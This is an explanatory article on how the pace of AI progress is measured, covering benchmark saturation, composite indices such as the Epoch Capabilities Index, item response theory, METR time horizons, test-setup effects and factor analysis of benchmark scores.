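# Measuring the pace of AI progress across labs, countries and modalities

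## What "the pace of AI progress" can refer to

The pace of AI progress is the speed at which artificial intelligence systems become more capable. Researchers, companies and governments estimate it mainly by giving successive systems the same tasks and plotting their scores against dates. Forecasters extend these plots to guess when AI will reach some threshold, and officials use them to judge how far one country leads another or how soon a rule will be out of date. People use the phrase for several different quantities, and a figure that is right for one can be badly wrong for another.

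### Tests, models and frontiers

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised, often quantitative test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. Some benchmarks are exam questions with short answers. Others have a model repair software on a computer or play an unfamiliar game. The score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that this score is only evidence from which people infer capability, not a direct measurement of it. For instance, a plain average assumes that every question is equally informative, an assumption evaluators rarely state.

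Benchmarks also become less useful once the best models all score close to the maximum, because the test no longer tells them apart. This is known as saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for it in 60 text benchmarks. For each one, they calculated a ratio R by dividing the gap between the highest and fifth-highest scores by the standard error of that gap. Their saturation index, exp(−R²), equals 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks came out at 0.7 or above, which means that the top five models were within about 0.6 of a standard error of one another. That count is fairly sensitive to the method. When the researchers changed how strongly test size affects the error, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, though their order hardly changed. The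 index also can't distinguish a test that models have mastered from one on which they are all stuck at a similar low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation.

Saturation of a sound test means that models can now do the task. It also makes pace harder to measure, because the trend line goes flat whether or not the models have stopped improving. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a toy model to illustrate the loss of precision. In that model, a score of 50% on the hardest private tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, locates a system on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a composite of many benchmarks) to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% locates it only to within about 4 points.

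The systems being tested differ in modality and access as well as quality. Modalities are the types of data that a system takes in or produces, such as text, images, video, speech or robot movements. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model because its developer has published the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. People can use a closed model only through its developer or a licensed host. "Open source" is a stricter label that also requires the release of things like source code and training data, though people still disagree about exactly which.

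Bengio and colleagues use "frontier" loosely, for particularly capable general-purpose AI. Measuring it requires a stricter definition, which is the best performance that any model in a stated group has reached by a given date. On a chart, the frontier stays flat until a model beats the record, then steps up, and it never goes down. It doesn't show how the typical model performs, and it may not describe any single model, since different models can hold the records for coding and image understanding.

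### Level, rate and lag

Headlines about the pace of AI progress conflate three quantities. The level is how capable the best system is on a given date. The rate is how fast that level rises. The lag is the time between one group reaching a level and another group reaching it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, covers models up to October 2025 and gives a figure for each quantity. None of these figures can be derived from the other two. For level, the best systems could complete more than 40% of software tasks that take a person an hour. For rate, the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models could finish was doubling about every eight months. For lag, AISI cited outside estimates that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months.

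In this invented example, developers A and B each gain 20 points every year on a capability index, starting before 2024. The lower rows show their scores on a single benchmark with a ceiling of 100%, converted from index points with an S-shaped (logistic) curve.

| | January 2024 | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, index points | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| B, index points | 90 | 110 | 130 |
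| Gap in index points | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gap as a share of A's points | 10% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| B's lag behind A | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| A, benchmark score | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| B, benchmark score | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| Gap in benchmark score | 23 points | 15 points | 3 points |

A and B improve at the same rate, so the gap in index points and the lag both stay constant. The percentage gap still shrinks every year, because the same 10 points are a smaller share of a larger score. The percentage also depends on where the index places its zero. Subtracting 80 from every index score changes nothing about either developer, but it makes the gap in January 2024 50%. On the benchmark, B seems to have almost caught up by 2026 only because A's score has almost no room left to rise.

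A reporter who looks only at points can also make the opposite mistake and write that B is falling behind when its lag hasn't changed. With steady growth, the gap in points is the rate multiplied by the lag, here 20 points a year times half a year, or 10 points. If both developers double their speed and B stays six months behind, the gap grows to 20 points and stays there.

Even for a single developer, the measured rate of progress depends on the period and the measure chosen. METR, a non-profit evaluator, tracks the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. The essay *METR Time Horizons* contrasts METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, with a doubling about every three and a half months among more recent models. Depending on where the fitted line begins, the same series therefore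 gives yearly growth of either a little over threefold or about tenfold. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted competing curves to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them.

### Choices to state before publishing a number

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a benchmark score as a function of the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompting method, the computing budget, the judge grading the answers and the date. A claim about pace depends on all of these and more. Anyone who publishes one should state at least the group of models and the tasks it covers, the date assigned to each model, the test setup and the price limit.

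A measure of progress depends on which group of models it covers. In the invented example, the frontier of all models is A's record, so it would not change if B shut down in 2025. Sometimes the available data limit the group. Of the 62 systems in Costa's audit, 26 had a METR time horizon, and all 26 were closed. None of the 35 open-weight models had one, so a trend in time horizons drawn from that record describes only closed models. Published figures for the gap between the United States and China conflict partly because of choices about which models to include.

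Two broad indices can disagree if they include different tasks. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compares an index kept by the developer Anthropic with Epoch AI's. His best guess is that they differ because Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic work (tasks in which the model acts over many steps), while mathematics has more influence at the top end of Epoch's. A finding can also depend on the choice of scale. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, tested its hypotheses on three scales of the frontier, and one result held on only two of them. Even a new version of the same test can stretch the scale. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its task suite, and found that each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. The sample is small,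 and the plausible range runs from barely above 1 to nearly 1.4, but someone who joined the two series without adjustment could mistake the change of version for faster progress.

A model can be dated by when its training ends, when staff begin to use it, or when the public gets it, which may be never. In January 2026, eWEEK's *Meta’s Superintelligence Labs Hits First Breakthrough AI Models* reported that Meta already had new models running internally and planned to release them publicly in the first half of the year. Release dates can also differ by place. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* documents models and features that reached those markets late or never, and images, audio and live video seem to face greater barriers than text. The choice of date can change the measured lag between developers. Suppose developer A holds every model back for three months after training,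 while developer B releases each model as soon as training ends. If B is six months behind by public release, it is nine months behind by the end of training.

The test setup is everything around the model during an evaluation, including the prompts, the tools, the allowance of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and the software that runs the test. It can change scores greatly. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of unfamiliar games that a player has to work out without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored at best 62.7% in a standard setup used for every developer, and 99.9% in one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long conversations. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the second setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the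 model* reports that the comparison that then spread, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used scores from different setups. ARC Prize now publishes both results for such models because they measure different things. A shared setup is fairer for comparing developers, while a tailored one comes closer to showing what a model can do with its maker's own tools.

Smaller differences are routine. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, changing only the surrounding software moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. Engineers at Anthropic found that up to 6% of tasks in one coding benchmark were failing because of faults in their computing cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

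The token allowance can bias the measured rate of progress as well as the level of performance. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. Raising the allowance from one million to ten million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, averaged over six models. On HealthBench, a medical test, a much larger increase added almost nothing. Models achieved these gains under generous rules, which let them submit many answers, counted any correct one, and in half the runs told them at once whether an answer was right. The FrontierMath sample was also only 12 problems. But on most of the benchmarks, newer models made better use of the extra tokens, solving harder tasks and succeeding more reliably. A small, fixed allowance will therefore tend to understate how much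 each generation has improved.

Each price limit has its own frontier. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of ARC Prize's 2025 contest on an earlier benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, scored 24% at $0.20 per task. That is a record for cheap systems, and the record for expensive ones may differ. The effect of a price limit also depends on the setup. All of Astra's runs in the standard setup cost more than $26,000, while the 99.9% run in the other setup cost about $19,000. An evaluator with a $20,000 limit could report the 99.9% score but no score from the standard setup. Partly for this reason, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost instead of ranking models on score alone.

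### Why people want one number, and why others distrust it

A single summary of AI progress is easier for a minister or a journalist to follow than forty separate lines on a chart. Similarly, Epoch AI says it collects benchmark results in one place because they are otherwise scattered and hard to compare. A summary that links many tests can also cover a longer period than any one of them, since a benchmark is informative only from when models begin to score on it until they saturate it. A fixed formula also limits cherry-picking, because a developer with dozens of benchmarks to choose from can nearly always find some on which its new model leads. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which is critical of averages, notes that developers who avoid them often report selected bundles of benchmarks and "best-in-class" results instead, and that readers still draw general conclusions from these.

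Critics object to how an index combines different scores. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that putting a legal test and a quantitative test on the same scale from 0 to 1 does not make a gain of 0.05 the same amount of improvement on both. Equal weights don't solve the problem, because a component whose scores vary more will still have more influence on the total. Specialized models are affected most. *Frontier Lag* cites Epoch AI's own warning that narrow models may get a low index score while being very capable in their field. Costa would stop looking for a better single number and keep a portfolio of measures, each with a stated purpose.

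*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out a method for placing many benchmarks on one scale, acknowledges that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do. It also finds that the number predicts scores on individual benchmarks well. So the dispute is mostly over how often exceptions to this pattern matter. An average loses little if the model that is better at coding is nearly always better at mathematics and vision too, but if models rank differently across these skills, it hides differences that a buyer or regulator may want to know about.

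## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 78% on one set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. The reasoning setting was the same both times, so the difference comes from the tests. The average of the two scores, 48.5%, depends as much on the choice of tests as on the model. Averages mislead even more when models have taken different tests, because a model tested only on easy questions looks better than it is. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) describes the same problem within a single benchmark, where a model's average on a subset of questions also reflects how hard those questions are. Exam designers address this with item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale, so that students who took different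 exams can be compared.

### How the fit works

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind apply a version of this idea to whole benchmarks. They give each model one number and each benchmark two, and assume that these three numbers predict the score:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α_b, sets how fast scores rise as capability passes that point. It is steeper when the questions are closer in difficulty, because a model that can solve one then needs little more capability to solve most of them.

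Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the public index that grew out of this work. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and about 13 more on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. WeirdML therefore separates models over a wider range of capability, while ARC-AGI separates them more sharply over a narrow one.

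Scores on real tests don't always range from 0 to 100%. Random guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and faulty questions can keep a perfect model below 100%. For a separate index built from WeirdML results, Epoch AI corrected for both by subtracting the guessing rate from the score and dividing by the difference between the highest achievable score and the guessing rate. With a guessing rate of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%.

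Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models do little to connect one test with another. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own runs, which use a consistent setup, and others from outside sources whose setups vary.

The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all together to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values keeps the estimates from becoming extreme where there are few data. The program does not use information about when a model came out, how much computing power its training took, or which benchmarks are expected to be hard.

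The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, because the equation uses only the difference between the two. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves them unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. The estimates changed very little when they fixed other benchmarks instead.

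### Placing two models that never took the same test

In this invented example, model P took only an easy test and model Q took only a hard one. Models R and S took both, so their results link the two tests. The easy test is the anchor, with difficulty 0 and slope 1.

| | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| S | 95% | 50% | 3 |
| P | 88% | not taken (38% predicted) | 2 |
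| Q | not taken (99% predicted) | 73% | 5 |

Inverting the curve gives a model's capability from its score. The natural logarithm of score/(1 − score), called the log-odds, equals α_b(C_m − D_b). On the easy test, the log-odds equal the capability, so R's 73% gives 1 and S's 95% gives 3. S scores 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty equals S's capability, 3. R's capability is two units below that difficulty, and its score of 27% is −1 in log-odds, so the hard test's slope is 0.5.

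With both tests on the scale, P's 88% on the easy test gives it a capability of 2. Q's 73% on the hard test is a log-odds of 1, and dividing by the slope of 0.5 puts Q two units above the test's difficulty, at a capability of 5. Q is three units ahead of P despite its lower score.

The result is only as reliable as the links between the tests. If S had scored 97% on the easy test instead of 95%, the same arithmetic would put the hard test's difficulty at about 3.5 and Q's capability at about 6. A change of two percentage points in another model's score on a nearly saturated test would therefore move Q's estimated capability by almost a whole unit. A real index has many bridging models, so one odd score matters less, but some parts may still have few links. Anthropic's internal version of the ECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to hugobowne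 in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, too few results connect it to Epoch AI's public data for scores on the two indices to be directly comparable.

### The public index and what its points mean

According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI uses 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI still uses the paper's equation but now fits it with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model rather than a single best estimate. The fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Because these two scores are fixed, they have no margin of error, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

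A score such as 150 has meaning only relative to other scores. A ten-point increase anywhere on the scale multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark (the expected score divided by the shortfall from 100%) by the same factor. With the slopes Epoch AI lists, that factor is about 2.2 for WeirdML and about 8 for ARC-AGI.

The index has no human score for comparison. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilds it with groups of people among the test-takers, from the average person up to committees of experts. Its single-scale version leaves out benchmarks that people find easy, such as ARC-AGI. This affects where "human level" falls on the scale, since a test can be easy for people and hard for models.

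### How fast the index has risen

Ho and colleagues found that capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67) among models that set a record at release. That is about the gap between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. The estimate hardly depends on any one benchmark, since the median across 100 random selections of benchmarks was 0.54. It depends more on the period covered, and adding the sparse results from before 2023 lowers it to 0.42.

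One of the paper's units is roughly 24 ECI points, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart in the paper's estimates and 20 points apart on the ECI. A rate of 0.55 units a year is therefore about 13 ECI points a year.

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the record-setting models of two groups. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have gained 14 points a year since the first of them appeared in September 2024, while other models gained 6. The line for other models ends in February 2025 because Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so this is partly a comparison of two periods. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI notes that developers also began to use more computing power when models answer questions and more reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts.

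In the September data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored highest at 162.5, followed by GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1. Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and the other three intervals are about as wide, so the index can't reliably rank these four models. Fable 5's interval covers more than five months of progress at 14 points a year.

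Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* dates the acceleration differently, to April 2024, with a rise of about 8 points a year before then and about 15 afterwards. Ho and colleagues found a break in the same month, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, when they ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average. The April 2026 report is stronger evidence, because it judged each candidate curve by how well it predicted later results that were not used in the fit. Separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted these results best on the three measures that showed acceleration. Those measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The break in April 2024 also came five months before the first reasoning model, so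 reasoning models may not be the whole explanation, or the estimated date may be slightly off.

The paper also translates its scale into METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted the relation on about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58)

A rise of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, so the horizon doubles every 4.1 months. This agrees with the footnote, which gives about four months, but not with the main text, which gives around five. A doubling time of five months corresponds to 0.45 units a year, the bottom of the confidence interval, and the top of the interval gives 3.4 months. This range leaves out the uncertainty in the conversion formula. A rule of thumb from Epoch AI gives a similar figure. When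 the index launched, five ECI points matched about one doubling of the time horizon, so at 14 points a year the horizon would double every 4.3 months.

### Fitting single tasks

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) stays closer to the original exam method. To compare the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with its American rivals, CAISI (2026) fitted a curve to results on individual tasks, each marked right or wrong. The chance that model i solves task j is σ(θ_i − δ_j), where θ_i is the model's capability and δ_j is the task's difficulty. Statisticians call this a one-parameter model because each task has a difficulty but no slope. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicted results well, but it assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. A fit with slopes could give a badly worded task a shallow slope and so less influence.

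CAISI reports capability in points, with every 200 points multiplying a model's odds of solving a given task by about 3. This matches the chess Elo system, in which 400 points mean tenfold odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 4.5 times those of Opus 4.6. On a task where Opus 4.6 has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 82% of the time.

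A fit to individual tasks needs explicit weights, because otherwise a benchmark with thousands of questions would far outweigh one with fifty. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. Its main comparison used nine benchmarks, including three mathematics contests and only one test of abstract reasoning, so the abstract reasoning test counts as much as the three contests together. These weights reflect a judgement about what matters, but readers can see them. The weights in the paper's method depend on which benchmarks happen to have scores, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its influence.

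CAISI also controls the token budget and the surrounding software, which removes some of the differences in setup that affect scores collected from many sources. It can do this because it runs the tests itself, but that limits how many models and benchmarks it covers. Its chart has 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

### Averages, votes and task lengths

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that tests and compares AI models, is a weighted average of evaluation scores and does not estimate difficulties. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 covers nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* gives the example of Mistral Large 4, whose category scores of 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 average 26.0.

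HLE-Diamond, a general exam, has a weight of 10%, so an extra 10 percentage points on it raises the index by one point. An extra 10 points on a set of hard physics problems with the same weight also adds one point, no matter how much harder they are to gain. The largest knowledge-work test has no natural percentage, because its scoring relies partly on judges comparing pairs of submissions. Artificial Analysis converts the resulting Elo rating into a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, then freezes that score when the model joins the index. The test has a weight of 15%, so a lead of 200 Elo points adds 1.5 points to the index.

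Arena, a public website formerly called LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, relies on people's preferences. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The rating uses the same curve as CAISI's, with a second model in place of the task:

chance that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. A model can gain votes by being clearer or more pleasant as well as by being correct, and voters may not be able to check a difficult answer. Because models are compared with each other instead of scored on tests, the ratings have no upper limit, but they also have no fixed reference outside the pool of models and voters. Ho and colleagues point out that such ratings need repeated human votes, whereas their method reuses existing results and rates the benchmarks as well as the models.

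METR's time horizon also rests on a logistic curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the chance of success as σ(β(log h − log t)), where t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is a slope fitted to each model. This has the same form as the Rosetta Stone equation, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. But METR gets the difficulties by timing people, or from expert estimates where it has no usable times, instead of inferring them from the models' scores. People can therefore understand the unit without knowing any models, but the measure assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. *BRIDGE* (2026) combines the two approaches by estimating task difficulty from models' results and then aligning it with human completion times.

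The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who already knows the project. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do half of everything a professional does in two hours, nor does it mean that the model works for two hours. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of METR's tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

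| Measure | What a difference means | Comparisons it supports |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 14 points: a year of frontier progress at the recent rate | Any two models in the same fit, even with no test in common |
| CAISI's scale | 200 points: about three times the odds of solving a given task | Models that CAISI ran under the same budgets |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1 point: one percentage point of the weighted average | Models scored on the same version |
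| Arena rating | 100 points: the higher-rated model should win about 64% of decisive votes | Models in the same ranking on the same date |
| METR's time horizon | A doubling: tasks that take a skilled person twice as long | Models tested on the same task suite, for similar work |

The ECI also has versions for single fields, such as mathematics and software engineering. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 is better at mathematics than expected for its overall level. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales all these versions to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether mathematics is advancing faster than software engineering.

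### How these scales go wrong

Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because low scores alone can't determine both difficulty and slope. If every model tested so far has scored about 5%, for example, the scores are consistent with a slope of 1 and a difficulty 2.9 units above the models, or with a slope of 2 and a difficulty only 1.5 units above them. Only higher scores can show which is right. Scores bunched near zero and a wide margin of error on the difficulty are signs of this problem. A claim that a benchmark is years beyond current models may therefore depend on one of the least certain estimates in the fit.

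A model's score can also change when nobody has retested it. Epoch AI fits all its data together, so a new result for one model can shift the scores of others. In June, ProPakistani (2026) reported ECI scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September they were 162.5 and 161.7. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* to 153.1. These shifts are about as large as a month of progress, so it is best to measure short lags with scores from the same download.

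A weighted average of benchmark scores can change sharply when its tests change. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that the top models scored 50 or below on version 4.0, compared with 73 on the previous version. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three tests with newer versions, removed one and changed the weights. In August, new grading models and an update to one test raised scores slightly, and Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Opus 5 first with 63. Comparing that 63 with the 73 from the older version would wrongly suggest that AI had got worse.

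Rerunning old models on the new tests would solve this, but it often isn't possible. When METR enlarged its task suite, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had a time horizon on the old one. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that some models were no longer publicly available and that others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software around them.

Choosing the best of several results creates a different bias. When Ho and colleagues had scores for one model under several settings, they kept the highest. If five runs of a model differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the best will average 2.3 points above the model's true score. This favors models that evaluators test more often, and if newer models have more reasoning settings to try, part of that advantage will look like progress. Readers could see the problem if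 a table listed the number of runs and settings for each model.

Selective reporting has a similar effect, and Epoch AI runs its own tests partly to offset it. The organisation also sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is. Ho and colleagues checked for such distortion by fitting the same models twice, once on benchmarks that leading developers report and once on those they don't. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first set, equivalent to less than three months of progress, and the difference could be due to chance.

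Data are often thinnest for the newest models, the ones people most want to compare. The best systems score near 100% on old benchmarks, and the hardest new benchmarks may have few results. The ECI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, and even some models that pass have very uncertain ECI scores. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, scores 143.8 with a 90% interval from 140.5 to 157.8, and the width of that interval is equivalent to about 15 months of progress at the recent rate. A wide or lopsided interval like this is a reason to leave a model out of a close comparison.

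METR's suite is nearing its limit in the same way. It has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Near that limit, estimates depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then repeated the fit after changing the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The hypothetical model was strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The real model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and pushed the point where it crosses 50% towards longer tasks.

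Leaving out the public tasks also cut Opus 4.6's horizon, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR treats the drop mostly as a sign of how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the penalty term of its fit that had also inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less, which made the measured trend slightly less steep.

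## Testing whether one scale is enough

The equation behind the ECI gives each model a single capability score, so apart from noise it predicts the same ranking of models on every benchmark. If one model is better at coding and another at science, the fit has to treat part of that difference as error. Two kinds of test can show whether this loses anything important. A structural test looks for a second dimension, meaning agreement among some benchmarks that overall ability doesn't explain. A predictive test hides one benchmark's scores and checks whether several numbers per model predict them better than one number does.

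### Factor analysis

Structural tests usually rely on factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden variables behind the correlations among many measured ones. As Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain it. The equivalent for AI is a general factor, the one dimension that accounts for most of the agreement between benchmarks. In its simplest form, the model is:

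z(m, b) = λ_b f_m + u(m, b)

Here z is the score of model m on benchmark b, in standard deviations above or below the average model, and f_m is the model's general ability. The loading λ_b measures how strongly the benchmark reflects that ability. The term u covers everything else, including luck and any skill that only this benchmark tests.

If the equation is right, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. Squaring a loading gives the share of the benchmark's variance (the spread of its scores) that the factor explains, here 81% and 64%. Suppose two coding tests correlate at 0.85, as do two vision tests, but every coding test correlates with every vision test at 0.64. No set of four loadings produces that pattern, so the model needs another factor to separate coding from vision. With only one vision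 test, the difference would be counted in u, because factor analysis can find a skill only if at least two benchmarks share it.

Principal component analysis, a related method, builds weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the total variance as possible, including noise. Each component's eigenvalue is the number of benchmarks' worth of variance it captures, so in a set of twelve benchmarks, a component with an eigenvalue of 6 captures half the variance. To decide how many components are real, researchers often use parallel analysis. They generate random scores for the same number of models and benchmarks, and keep only the components whose eigenvalues are larger than chance would normally produce.

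### One set of scores, two answers

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied both tests to a 6 July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Zhu wanted to know whether four "economic" benchmarks, meant to resemble paid work, measure something that academic benchmarks don't. The four are GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line work), and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking (using tools to serve a simulated customer). The other eight benchmarks cover areas such as graduate-level science, research coding and long documents. None of the twelve includes images.

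A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting. Of 548 configurations, 421 had enough scores to enter the study, but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The main results are based on those 96.

The first eigenvalue was 9.53, or 79.4% of the total variance, while the first eigenvalue of random data rarely exceeded 1.79. The second eigenvalue in the real data was 0.91, below its random threshold of 1.57, so parallel analysis kept one factor. A lone factor accounts for 100% of the common variance (the variance that benchmarks share) by definition, so Zhu extracted three to measure how dominant the first one is. Their squared loadings summed to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, so the first factor accounted for 7.79 out of 10.45, or 74.5%, of the common variance.

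Newer models also score higher on this factor, and release date alone explains about half of its variation. Zhu adjusted for this by fitting a line to each benchmark's scores over time and repeating the analysis on the residuals, the amounts by which models beat or missed the score expected for their date. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so the main sample is not enough to establish that the adjustment lowers the share at all. Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points in advance and reported the result as a failure, but that threshold came from a misreading of an earlier study, so missing it by 0.1 points means little. With only one configuration per model, the share started at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 points.

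Under the preset rule, the economic benchmarks would count as a separate ability only if parallel analysis kept a factor on which all four loaded at least 0.40 and more strongly than on any other factor. The benchmarks failed this test because parallel analysis still kept only one factor after the date adjustment. When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, all four benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But a set of hard terminal coding tasks (0.82) and a general knowledge test (0.69) also loaded mainly on that factor. Both loadings are higher than those of the economic benchmarks τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, so "economic" is a doubtful name for the factor.

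For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and summarized each model's other eleven scores, either as a plain average or as three factor scores. Zhu then fitted a linear formula to four-fifths of the configurations and used it to predict the hidden scores of the rest. The factors were recalculated each time without the hidden benchmark or the held-out configurations, so that neither could influence the prediction.

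The typical error was 0.474 standard deviations with the average and 0.433 with three factors, compared with about 1 for guessing the mean every time. The average therefore explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The gain is small but unlikely to be chance, since squared error fell by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The choice of single number also matters, because the first of the three factors, used alone, had an error of 0.950, hardly better than guessing the mean.

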